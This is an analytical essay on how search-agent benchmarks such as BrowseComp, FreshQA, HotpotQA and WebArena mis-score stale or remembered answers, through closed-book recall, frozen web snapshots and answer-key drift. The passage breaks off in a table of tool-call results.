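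A correlation of 0.74 is still substantial. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 take the first three places on both benchmarks, so someone who picked a model by its BrowseComp score would have chosen well. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only eleven models. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.87 could easily be chance.

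Most of the reordering comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which is last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation over the other ten models rises to about 0.92. Its small drop may mean that it searches well but can answer little from memory, as the study suggests, or that something else lowered its BrowseComp score. A closed-book score for the model would help distinguish between these explanations.

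The study's argument from the gaps between models is weaker. The gap between the best and worst open models shrinks from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp, which the researchers attribute to removing the advantage of broad knowledge. But all the scores are lower on LiveBrowseComp, so the gap would shrink anyway. The worst open model scores about three quarters as much as the best on both benchmarks, so the relative gap changes little.

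I am therefore not much persuaded by the ranking claim alone, and the wider finding doesn't depend on it. Two agents can keep the same ranking while both scores overstate how well they find unfamiliar facts.

#### New facts and changed facts

LiveBrowseComp tests whether an agent can find facts the model never learned, but stale answers come from facts it learned before they changed. The short film from March 2026 had no earlier title for a model to recall, so an agent that doesn't search can only guess, refuse or make something up. According to The Decoder, the team also discards questions with unstable answers. This keeps the answer key accurate but removes the facts most likely to produce stale answers. An agent could score very well and still name last year's chief executive as the current one when it is confident in that answer.

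The near-zero closed-book scores won't last either, because the questions are public and models trained on data from mid-2026 or later can learn the facts behind them. According to the study, its 90-day window is only approximate, since some facts leak or are announced before the event and models have different cutoffs, and the benchmark is expensive to expand because it requires so much expert checking.

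### Other closed-book results and newer models

*DeepStress* reports an independent test in which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, given no documents, answered 54% to 69% of a sample of HotpotQA questions but at most 2% of a sample from BrowseComp-Plus. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that BrowseComp-Plus depends on retrieved evidence, and they describe its material as too recent for current models to know. This appears to conflict with the 2026 study, in which models answered 20% to 44% of BrowseComp-Plus.

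The two results are compatible. *DeepStress* used the smaller GPT-5 models and open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the open models in the 2026 study have 230 billion or more. Larger models generally remember more rare facts, and the 2026 study also gave its models four attempts and told them to guess. Any claim that a benchmark is safe from recall therefore has to name the model, because one model can answer almost none of the questions from memory while another answers nearly half of the same set.

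*REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on training search agents, made a similar comparison three months before the LiveBrowseComp study. It reports that several strong systems kept a "non-trivial accuracy without tools", and suggests that this is due to broader training data and overlap between that data and the benchmarks. This is only partial support, because the LiveBrowseComp researchers built on REDSearcher's agent software and the two teams share members.

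No one seems to have published comparable closed-book scores for models released since spring 2026. These models would probably score higher on BrowseComp and GAIA, since newer training data contains more about the subjects of those benchmarks' frozen questions. A large independent replication that gives every model one attempt per question and the same reasoning settings would be more useful than another ranking.

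Some newer models appear to rely on memory even while they search. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, checked whether the domain of each web page an agent tried to open had appeared in earlier search results. If it had, the agent had presumably found the page there. If not, the model had supplied the address from memory. Anthropic's Fable 5 supplied the address from memory in 26.7% of its attempts. The rate was about half that for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 and below 5% for every other system, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did it in none of its 1,093 attempts.

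These agents remember where to look, typically going straight to sites such as that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Remembering a site's address is different from remembering a company's revenue, because an agent that opens the latest filing gives a current answer. A closed-book test can't detect this skill because the agent has no browser. However, addresses supplied from memory failed more often than those found by searching, either because the model had invented them or because the site blocked the visit.

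## Which kinds of question hide a stale answer?

A closed-book score measures how much a model can answer from memory, but not how much of that memory is out of date. Whether a benchmark reveals outdated answers depends largely on what its questions are about.

An answer can't go stale if the fact can't change. A benchmark exposes a stale answer when it marks that answer wrong and a fresh one right, and rewards it when it does the reverse. If both would get the same score, the benchmark hides any staleness in the agent's knowledge.

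Two benchmarks supply examples of every kind of question. GAIA mostly avoids facts that change, while FreshQA, a set of 600 questions introduced in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), includes them on purpose. The table assumes that nobody revises the gold answers.

| Kind of question | Example | Stale answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled historical fact | At-bats in 1977 of the Yankee with the most walks that season | Impossible |
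| Answered from an attached file | Food sales in a restaurant chain's spreadsheet | Impossible |
| Pinned to a date or page version | US butterfat standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020 | Hidden |
| Growing list or count | The US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east | Usually hidden; rewarded once a new entry changes the answer |
| Slowly changing fact | Number of vehicle models Tesla offers | Exposed if the change came before the key, rewarded if it came after |
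| Fast-changing fact | Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor | Exposed at first; before long the fresh answer fails too |
| "Latest" or "current" with no date | Most recent winner of the board game prize Spiel des Jahres | Exposed until the next award, then rewarded if the model remembers the winner in the key |

The rows for changing facts overlap because they are based on both how quickly a fact changes and whether the question's wording asks for the "latest" one. The Brad Pitt question fits two of these rows.

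### GAIA mostly asks about a fixed past

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 of GAIA's easiest questions, which it uses to study how much an agent's answers vary between runs. Thirteen ask about past events or finished documents, such as which country sent the fewest athletes to the 1928 Olympics. Six are self-contained puzzles, and six name a date or a version of a page. Only two ask about something that could still change. A stale answer could therefore affect very few of these scores, though one or two borderline questions could be classified differently and the 27 may not represent the harder levels.

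Even the two exceptions are fairly safe. One asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record pace. Kipchoge took 30 seconds off his own record in 2022, but both times round to 17 thousand hours, so a model that uses the older record still gets the point.

The other exception is the question about presidents' birthplaces. The list of birthplaces grows with almost every new president, but the answer depends only on the list's two extremes. The answer last changed in 2009, when Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, took office. A question about how many people have been president would go out of date much sooner.

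Questions with an attached file are also safe, because the data in the file won't change. In one example from Mialon and colleagues, the agent receives an Excel file of menu sales and has to add up everything except drinks. GPT-4 loaded the file, summed the food columns and got the gold answer, $89,706.00. Even a model that had memorised the total would be right. The question is a useful test of whether an agent can read a spreadsheet, but it doesn't test current knowledge.

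### Pinning a question to a date

One GAIA question includes a picture of a pint of ice cream. The agent has to work out how far the pint's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The gold answer is +4.6.

The date in the question keeps +4.6 correct, but it also hides stale answers. If the standard changed tomorrow, a model that still treated the old figure as current would get the point, and so would an agent that had the new figure but looked up the 2020 version of the page. Readers couldn't tell from the score that the model was out of date. An agent that used the new standard would rightly lose the point, because it would have answered a different question.

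The astronaut question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find the NASA group he belonged to, and say which member of that group had spent the least time in space "as of August 2023", leaving out anyone who never flew. The answer, White, is presumably Edward White, who died in 1967, so it had probably been settled for decades and didn't need a cutoff date.

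The date matters more in another question from Kher and colleagues' list, which asks which pitchers had the numbers before and after Taishō Tamai's "as of July 2023". Baseball teams change their players and numbers, so an agent that opens this season's roster may well name the wrong people. It has to find a roster from that time, which takes some search skill. A question with a fixed date therefore still tests whether an agent can find past information, although a model with good data from 2023 may not need to search at all.

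Putting a date in the Tamai question is a reasonable tradeoff for the benchmark, since an undated version would need a new answer key whenever the roster changed. But people who use an assistant usually want to know who is on the team now.

### FreshQA's revised answers

Vu and colleagues sorted their questions into four categories, each with 150 questions in the original set. Answers to never-changing questions almost never change. Answers to slow-changing questions typically change over several years, and answers to fast-changing questions typically change within a year or less. False-premise questions assume something untrue. For example, one asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, but he wasn't allowed to play in that tournament.

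FreshQA's team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. For the rest, they recorded the year the answer last changed and a date for the next review. In autumn 2024 the project's page, FreshLLMs, listed 35 dated versions of the set from the previous eight months, roughly one a week. The answers are therefore not frozen as long as somebody keeps revising them, but a downloaded copy does not receive those revisions.

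A question can also move between categories. Vu and colleagues note that a question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse has a false premise until he marries again. A change can also create a false premise. In a 2025 version of FreshQA, the answer to "Who is the X Corp.'s CEO?" is that the company has none, because Linda Yaccarino had resigned. Grading with the revised key therefore catches a model that gives the stale answer, Yaccarino.

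The categories describe how often an answer is expected to change, so an answer labeled slow-changing can still go out of date soon after it is written. The 2023 paper gives five as the answer to its slow-changing question about Tesla. That answer needed revising about two months after the paper came out, when Tesla delivered its first Cybertrucks.

A question in the never-changing category can still reveal a stale answer if its one change came after the model's training. For example, one question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. It did in 2023, and the answer will now stay "yes", but a model trained on data from 2021 would have learned that the novel was still under copyright.

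An early experiment shows how well an up-to-date key can work. In April 2023, Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, with and without Google results in its prompt. Under strict marking, which fails a response for any false or outdated claim, the search results raised GPT-4's score from 4.0% to 77.6% on slow-changing questions, from 12.0% to 59.2% on fast-changing ones, and from 64.3% to 94.4% on never-changing ones.

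Search helped most on questions whose answers were likely to have changed since 2021, as expected when the answer key is newer than the model's training data. Not all of the gain came from replacing stale answers, because without search results GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions.

### What high scores without the internet mean

Newer models do far better on FreshQA from memory. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested seven models without internet access on FreshQA and on their own benchmark of questions about recent news. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from groups of articles about the same event, and a person checked the 200 used here, which concern events from November and December 2025.

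| Model, without internet | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 47.4 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 42.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 34.4 | 14.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0 | 40.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 12.0 |

The scores are percentages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often solve time-sensitive benchmarks through memorisation alone, even the parts meant to emphasise recent information. This seems partly right, but several other factors also raise the FreshQA scores.

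Only 154 of FreshQA's 600 questions were fast-changing in this test. Going by the percentages, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 84% of the other 446 correctly and GPT-5.2 about 81%. Many of those questions have answers a model should be able to recall. Others have false premises, which a model can often spot without recent knowledge. By 2023, GPT-4 already got 84% of the false-premise questions about the period before 2022 right under lenient marking.

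On the fast-changing questions, which are a fairer comparison, the two models' scores fall to about 47%. How surprising this is depends on the gap between the dates of each model's training data and the answer key. If a prize goes to a new winner once a year and a model's knowledge is six months older than the key, the model will have missed the latest award about half the time, so it would score roughly 50% without guessing. Zhang and colleagues say they used the latest version of FreshQA but don't give its date. If that version was older than the models' training data, recalling the answers would have been even easier.

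Some old answers also become correct again. Vu and colleagues point out that "Succession" was the most recent winner of the Emmy for best drama series when they wrote their paper, but it had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the right winner without knowing about the later award.

Models can also answer correctly by guessing. One LiveNewsBench question asks which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. GPT-5.2 and several other models correctly answered that it was the CIA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge of the agency's history of covert operations. If models can get 10% to 21.5% on news from after their training, some of their FreshQA score presumably comes from guessing too.

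Finally, the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Vu and colleagues describe their questions as relatively simple, while a typical LiveNewsBench question requires several articles. Recency alone therefore can't explain the gap of about 50 points between the overall scores.

FreshQA is still not a good test of whether an agent searched, because the best models can score the point on nearly half of even the fast-changing questions without looking anything up. If the key was current, those recalled answers were up to date. A lookup could make a difference on the remaining questions, so dropping FreshQA because of its closed-book scores would throw away useful questions.

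### Live benchmarks leave out changing answers

LiveNewsBench measures search. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking scored 10.0% without the internet and 84.5% when it could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. But the benchmark's question-writing instructions exclude facts that are likely to change, such as fluctuating statistics or the number of victims of an event. One example question, about how many aid trucks would enter Gaza in the first phase of a ceasefire, was rejected partly because the terms of the agreement could change.

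*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar filter. The team removed candidate questions whose answers might change within the 90-day window, such as box-office totals, live standings and chart positions.

These filters keep the answer keys accurate, but they also leave both benchmarks testing only whether an agent can find new facts, and not whether it replaces an old belief with a current one. An agent that searches only when it has no answer of its own could do very well on both and still name the former chief executive when asked who runs a company.

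Some facts that have replaced older ones can still get through the filters. The name of a new chief executive who is likely to stay could pass both, and a question about a recent event might happen to depend on who holds an office now. But neither benchmark is designed to find such cases or reports them separately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't study questions with shifting answers, and say they are working on an extension that does.

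### Tests that include changed facts

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few recent search benchmarks that include changed facts. It consists of questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. In the larger set, SEAL-HARD, 43.7% of the 254 questions have answers that change slowly and 25.2% have answers that change fast. Writers whose questions relied on recent information had to cite regularly updated sources, and the team promises to keep reviewing the answers.

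Questions about changed facts seem hard for models even with search. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 39.2% of the never-changing questions, 36.9% of the slow-changing ones and only 17.2% of the fast-changing ones. Search raised GPT-4.1's score from 1.6% to 17.2% on the fast-changing questions but lowered it from 21.5% to 17.7% on the never-changing ones. Adding search results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt lowered its score on slow-changing questions from 24.3% to 9.9%. Scores are low partly because the team kept revising each question until several models repeatedly failed it.

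Zhang and colleagues also tested models on SEAL-HARD without internet access. On its 64 fast-changing questions, GPT-5.2 scored 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 31.2%. Those scores are only 7 and 11 points above their LiveNewsBench scores, and with so few questions, chance could explain either gap. Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly worse on these questions than on LiveNewsBench. So models seem to gain much less from memory on hard questions than the FreshQA scores suggest.

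GPT-4.1 scored 1.6% on the fast-changing questions without search in Pham and colleagues' test and 21.9% in Zhang and colleagues', or about one correct answer compared with 14. If both teams used the same version of the model, it is very unlikely to have learned the answers between the tests. One prompt may have led to more guessing than the other, the answer key may have changed, and the teams used different models as judges. So closed-book scores from different papers aren't safe to compare, even for the same model and questions.

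SealQA's judge labels each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no separate label for stale answers. If a question asks for the current holder of a record, an agent that names the previous holder gets the same mark as one that makes up a name. Stale answers can therefore lower the score, but the score doesn't show how many there were.

*DynaQuest*, by Lin, Li and Ng, automatically compares versions of Wikipedia pages and turns differences in their infoboxes (the summary panels beside the articles) into questions. The comparison yields both the old value and the new one, so a scorer could in principle recognise an answer that used to be right.

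## What can a snapshot of the web not test?

DynaQuest needs two versions of a page to identify an answer that used to be right. Many agent benchmarks keep only one version and run the agent in a snapshot environment, which freezes both the source and the gold answer.

### Three saved copies

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017. They showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs from related articles, and the workers wrote questions that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that supported each answer. In the easier of two settings, a system receives ten paragraphs, including the two the worker saw. In the harder one, it has to find those two among the opening paragraphs of all articles, more than five million. Anyone can still download the processed text from HotpotQA's website and run the test on the sentences the workers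 read.

BrowseComp included questions and answers but no sources. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to find web pages that supported every clue. Annotators checked the saved pages, and where the evidence fell short they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The team kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. They then split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved Google's results for those, to add pages that look relevant but don't support the answer. The paper doesn't date the 100,195 documents in the finished collection, but the team presumably saved them between BrowseComp's release in April 2025 and the paper's own release in August.

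WebArena consists of working sites. Zhou and colleagues stocked the shop with about 90,000 products and the forum with 127,390 posts, and added a map of the northeastern United States and a copy of Wikipedia from May 2023. They give no dates for the data on the other sites. An agent can change these sites, for example by placing an order or deleting a review. Restarting a site from its original software image returns it to its starting state in a minute at most.

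### Why researchers save the web

On the live web, a site may block an automated visitor with a CAPTCHA or change its content between two agents' attempts. Zhou and colleagues built their own sites to avoid both problems. Some tasks would also do harm on a real site, such as deleting a reviewer's posts from a shop. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a system that automatically rebuilds real websites as test environments. Its reasons for doing so include safe isolation, reproducibility and control over the starting state.

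A fixed collection also lets researchers change one thing at a time. When Chen and colleagues replaced a keyword search tool with one that compares texts by meaning, GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 14.3% to 36.8%. On the live web, an improvement in a commercial search engine could produce gains like these, and readers might credit the agent. *LiveBrowseComp* also needed a fixed collection for its experiment that removed all the supporting evidence, because nobody can remove it from the internet.

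Small differences also become easier to interpret. *CAFE* reports that a small model scored 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus after training with the paper's method and 6.8% after training with GRPO, an alternative. That is a difference of seven or eight questions if the test used all 830. It could still be luck, but the search engine didn't change between the two tests.

These are good reasons, and researchers continue to build on fixed collections. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses three of them, the largest with 553 million documents. But a saved map page can't replace a service that computes answers on request, so Chen and colleagues dropped 42 BrowseComp questions that required distances from Google Maps.

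### A lookup that always matches the key

On the live web, a lookup returns v(T), the value on the test date. In a snapshot saved on date S, it returns v(S). If the key agrees with the saved pages, then v(S) = v(A), and a careful lookup is marked correct even if the value has since changed. BrowseComp-Plus nearly guarantees this agreement because annotators kept only questions whose gold answers the documents supported. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents supported the gold answers to the rest.

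One HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and in the saved Wikipedia text he plays for the Sacramento Kings. Sacramento traded him to the Indiana Pacers in February 2022, so the saved text would be out of date for a test run in 2023.

| Where the answer comes from | Answer | True in 2023? | Mark |
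|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from late 2016 | New Orleans Pelicans | No | Wrong |
| Memory from 2018 | Sacramento Kings | No | Right |
| Memory from 2023 | Indiana Pacers | Yes | Wrong |
| Lookup in the saved text | Sacramento Kings | No | Right |

Grading against the snapshot marks the answer from the oldest memory, from 2018, as wrong, so it can detect an answer that was already stale when somebody saved the page. But it also marks the only true answer in the table as wrong, and that answer came from the agent that searched.

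HotpotQA's original scoring could distinguish those two agents. Yang and colleagues include a joint score that requires a system to give the right answer and identify the sentences that support it. In the harder setting, their 2018 system got the answer exactly right 25.2% of the time, but got both the answer and the sentences exactly right only 2.6% of the time. An agent that recalled "Sacramento Kings" without opening the text would probably fail the joint score. An agent that had read the text would pass even though the supporting sentence about Hield is out of date, so the joint score tests whether an agent read the text, not whether its answer is current.

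BrowseComp-Plus works the same way. Chen and colleagues illustrate their labeling with a question about how many publications an author has. The gold answer is 7, and the supporting document is the author's own web page listing them. If the author publishes another paper, the live page will list eight, but the saved page will still list seven. A model that counts the new paper and answers eight will probably be marked wrong. The judge's instructions allow a small margin of error for numbers, but they also tell the judge not to argue for any answer other than the gold one.

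One WebArena task asks for the walking and driving times from the AMC Waterfront cinema to Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. The gold answer is 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. If a bridge closed and the real drive took 35 minutes, the saved map would still return 21, and an agent that reported 35 would be marked wrong.

When good agents all give the same "wrong" answer on the live web, it can mean the answer key is out of date. A snapshot also removes this warning sign. Agents keep finding the old value and are marked correct, so nobody has a reason to check the key.

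The saved copy and the answer key don't always have the same date. *CORE* tests agents on 232 questions derived from BrowseComp, which came out in 2025, but uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. If a fact changed between the two dates, an agent could report the page accurately and still be marked wrong. People checked these questions and their Wikipedia evidence, which should have removed most such cases if they used a similarly old copy.

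### Stored answers that never expire

Some agents keep results from earlier runs, and a snapshot makes those results look more reliable than they are. For example, one WebArena task is to find when the user last bought shampoo. An agent can find the date in the order history once and store it. Every later run starts from the same order history, so the stored date is always correct. In a real shop, it would go stale the next time the user bought shampoo.

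Inside WebArena, only the agent's own actions can make the stored date wrong. If another task has the agent order shampoo, the date of the last purchase changes. Restarting the site erases the order and makes the original date correct again, so an agent that had updated its record after the purchase would now have the wrong answer.

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), a paper on shared agent memory, fills the memory using 724 of WebArena's 812 tasks and tests agents on the other 88. The tasks come from 241 templates, about three from each, so many of the 88 probably share a template with one of the 724. This is a reasonable test of whether agents can use each other's experience. But no outside event changes the sites between filling the memory and using it, so the results can't show how often an agent should recheck what it has stored.

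### Private records and public facts

A model normally can't answer the shampoo question from its training, because Zhou and colleagues created the customer, whose history of more than 35 orders over two years exists only inside the environment. But the team published the benchmark's data in 2023, so a later model may have trained on it. The store's content manager also uses sample data from the software's official guide, which a model could have seen elsewhere.

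HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus contain only questions about public facts, and closed-book tests of both showed that some models can answer many of the questions from memory.

WebArena mixes private and public information, but its paper sorts the tasks by site and type of request, not by whether the answer is private. The paper's human test allows a partial breakdown. Five students attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template, and succeeded on 74.68% of the information tasks, 81.32% of the others and 78.24% overall. Those percentages are consistent with 79 information tasks and 91 tasks that required navigating or changing a site. An agent could not complete those 91 tasks, a little over half of the sample, by reciting an answer. The 79 information tasks include both private records, such as orders, and public facts, such as driving times.

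A model tested on WebArena without tools is also likely to score some points that don't come from memory. Some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible on its sites, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the correct answer to these is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are 36 such tasks, so a model that answered "N/A" to every task would score about 4.4%. The best GPT-4 agent in the paper scored 14.4%.

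Private records therefore prevent a model from recalling answers from general training data, but they don't stop an agent from reusing an answer it stored earlier. A high score on the shampoo question shows that an agent read the order history at some point, though not necessarily during the test.

### TimeWarp changes the design but not the facts

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested how agents perform when websites change over time. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and gave each one six designs, from the early web to the present. The designs differ in appearance, underlying code and the steps a visitor has to take. For example, some old pages have the search box at the bottom, and one modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. Agents attempt the same 231 goals in all six designs, for a total of 1,386 tasks.

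Agents that rely on a page's appearance were the most sensitive to these changes. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 2.6% of the tasks in the oldest design and 21.4% in the fourth when it worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. When it read the page's HTML instead, its scores ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. People completed about 97% of the tasks overall, with little variation between designs.

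Training on a single design made a text-based agent less adaptable. Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth design without extra training, but 9.7% after training on the oldest. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on the first five designs, it scored 29.7% on the unseen sixth, compared with 23.0% without extra training. They tested only open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so larger commercial agents may adapt better.

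Ishmam and Marino held the tasks and data fixed so that they could attribute any difference in scores to the design. This suits their purpose, but it means *TimeWarp* can't detect stale answers. The encyclopedia and news articles come from fixed copies of Simple English Wikipedia and Wikinews, and each question has the same gold answer in all six designs. If an agent stored the steps it took to find a fact in the oldest design, those steps may fail in the newest one, but if it stored the fact itself, it could repeat the answer in every design and be marked correct each time.

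## How large does the scoring error become as a benchmark ages?

The scoring error depends on how many gold answers are outdated. In July 2025, Jiang and colleagues counted the outdated answers in five popular question sets: SelfAware, TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA. These sets show how answers to ordinary factual questions go out of date, though none of them tests how well an agent searches.

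### Outdated answers in five question sets

A language model first picked the time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, the team's software searched Wikipedia and Google for each one, and a language model wrote a current answer from the results. Eight models answered the same questions without searching, and a language model judged which answers stated the same fact.

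For each question, this gives a gold answer g, a web answer w and a tested model's answer m. In the notation of the three dates, g is v(A) and w is an estimate of v(T). Jiang and colleagues define three metrics, all of them over the time-sensitive questions only:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with g ≠ w
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of questions with m = w and m ≠ g
- Temporal Alignment Gap = share with m = w, minus share with m = g

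The drift score depends only on the answer key. The misleading rate counts current answers that the key marks wrong. If the gap is positive, the model's answers match the web more often than they match the key, so an updated key would raise its score. None of the metrics counts outdated answers that the key marks right, but their share equals the misleading rate minus the gap, because answers that match both the key and the web cancel out in the gap.

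| Question set | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated | Drift score | Outdated share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 93 | 37.05% | 0.82% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 287 | 63.78% | 8.78% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 193 | 24.19% | 2.46% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 59 | 36.88% | 7.22% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 78 | 28.26% | 3.15% |

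The counts of time-sensitive and outdated questions are calculated from the paper's percentages. The last column suggests a much smaller problem than the drift scores do, and an anonymous reviewer objected that the paper left it out. The reviewer calculated that outdated answers affect less than 3.2% of the questions in three of the five sets. Jiang and colleagues replied that the errors occur only among time-sensitive questions, so dividing by the whole set understates them.

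The reviewer's denominator is useful for estimating how far a benchmark's overall score could be off. But a reader who wants to know whether a model's knowledge is current should look only at the time-sensitive questions, and the answer key is wrong on about a third of those.

The reviewers also complained that the paper measured a known problem without proposing a remedy, covered only factual questions, and relied on language models at every stage with few human checks. Jiang and colleagues, who published it as a short conference paper in March 2026, addressed whether checking for stale answers is practical. They told the reviewers that finding current answers to the 798 Natural Questions items cost $49.53, or about six cents each.

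### The highest and lowest drift scores look wrong

BoolQ's drift score of 63.78% is suspicious because the benchmark's questions have yes-or-no answers. If the score were right, the web answers would agree with the key less often than random guesses would.

The paper's other results also contradict the 63.78% figure. When a model's answer matches both the gold answer and the web answer, those two must match each other, so that gold answer hasn't drifted. Going by the paper's percentages, GPT-4o-mini matched both on 60.7% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, so at most about 39% of those gold answers can have drifted. The results for the other seven models also imply upper limits below 63.78%.

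The published drift score for Natural Questions, 24.19%, seems too low. GPT-4o-mini matched the web answer but not the key on 24.1% of the questions, and the key but not the web answer on another 11.0%. The key and the web answer must differ on all of these, so drift should be at least 35%. The judge compared each pair of answers separately and agreed with people 97% of the time, so a few contradictions are normal. But gaps of 11 and 24 points are too large to explain this way.

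Both figures also appear elsewhere in the paper, identical to two decimals, as the rates at which the model Qwen2.5-14B agreed with the web answers on the same two sets. Somebody may have copied them into the wrong table. Whatever the cause, the range of 24% to 64% is not safe to quote. For BoolQ, a drift of at most 39% would mean at most 5.4% of the whole set is outdated. For Natural Questions, the outdated share would be at least 3.6%.

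#### Errors in the web answers

The other three scores are uncertain as well. Human checkers accepted 94 of 105 sampled web answers (89.52%). When a gold answer is still true, a wrong web answer will usually differ from it and be counted as drift. If all the errors were of this kind, SelfAware's 28% would fall to about 18%. Errors can also hide drift, since a search may return an old page that agrees with the key. The instructions for judging whether the evidence was sufficient allowed data that wasn't the most recent.

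The language model also sorted the questions imperfectly. In a check of 150 questions, it found every time-sensitive one, but its scores imply that about one in six of those it selected had answers that couldn't change. The drift score compares the key only with the web of 2025, so a gold answer that was wrong from the start looks the same as one that has gone out of date.

#### Older sets are not always more outdated

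Drift does not rise steadily with age in these data. TriviaQA is five years older than TruthfulQA but has almost the same drift score. Jiang and colleagues attribute SelfAware's relatively low score to its recent release, but its answerable questions are much older than the benchmark itself.

A set's subject matter probably affects the scoring error as much as its age does, since a question about a head of government goes out of date sooner than one about a national capital. The team also searched on only one occasion, so the table compares different sets of different ages. Measuring how fast a benchmark's answers become outdated would require checking the same benchmark repeatedly.

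### How much did the old keys change models' scores?

Some of the tested models were trained on data newer than the answer keys. The models' misleading rates ranged from about 8% to 24% of time-sensitive questions. The gap was positive in 70% of the 40 pairings of model and question set, meaning that the model's answers agreed more with the web of 2025 than with the key.

Multiplying the gap by the share of time-sensitive questions gives the effect on a model's overall score, an adjustment Jiang and colleagues also use. Updating the key would change scores by between −1.7 points, for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, and +3.1 points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 would lose points because the old key marks more of its outdated answers right than it marks current answers wrong.

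Errors of this size can change a ranking when they raise one model's score and lower another's. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 scored 15.3 points higher than Ministral 8B against the answer key but 2.0 points lower against the web answers. The gap shifted by about 17 points on those questions, or 2.4 points on the whole of BoolQ. Both models came out in the second half of 2024, so release dates alone don't show which model will benefit from an old key.

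The results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B warrant more caution because both models also helped write the web answers. On four of the five sets, they agreed with those answers more than any other model did. They may have had more current knowledge, but if they filled gaps in the search results from memory when writing the answers, they were partly being compared with themselves.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about modern agents. Seven of the eight models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, OpenAI has not published the size of the eighth, and none could search. An agent that always found the current answer would be marked wrong on every outdated question, so its misleading rate would equal the drift score. On TruthfulQA it would lose about 7 points, more than twice as much as GPT-4o-mini did.

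### Tasks on live websites

Answers that come from live websites can go out of date much faster. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge. Each task starts at a real website, often a statistics portal or a ranking, and requires the agent to find one value that a grader can check exactly.

Han developed an agent on 100 public tasks and found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition from the site's. In one case, the reference answer and the site gave global warming potential over different periods, one 20 years and the other 100. An agent that answered every task correctly could therefore score no more than 87 out of 100.

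The 13 tasks may overstate drift, because Han doesn't separate changed data from differing definitions, which may have been there from the start. The count is also approximate and comes from one researcher examining his own agent's failures. But it may miss outdated answers on the 16 sites that Han couldn't reach from his network. The benchmark dates from 2026, so unless its writers collected the answers long before publishing them, much of the drift happened within months.

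An early version of the agent also answered from memory when a CAPTCHA blocked it. If the remembered figure is as old as the answer key, the agent earns a point that it would lose by reading the current figure on the site.

#### Repeating the same tool calls

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) measured changes in the sources instead of the answers. Its agents use Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give programs a standard way to reach outside services such as legal databases or market data. The team reran 246 recorded sequences of successful tool calls on the live servers and compared the results without using a language model.

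Only 33% of the 938 completed calls returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because an interface had changed or stored data had vanished. The team excluded another 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons.

| Kind of server | Completed calls | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
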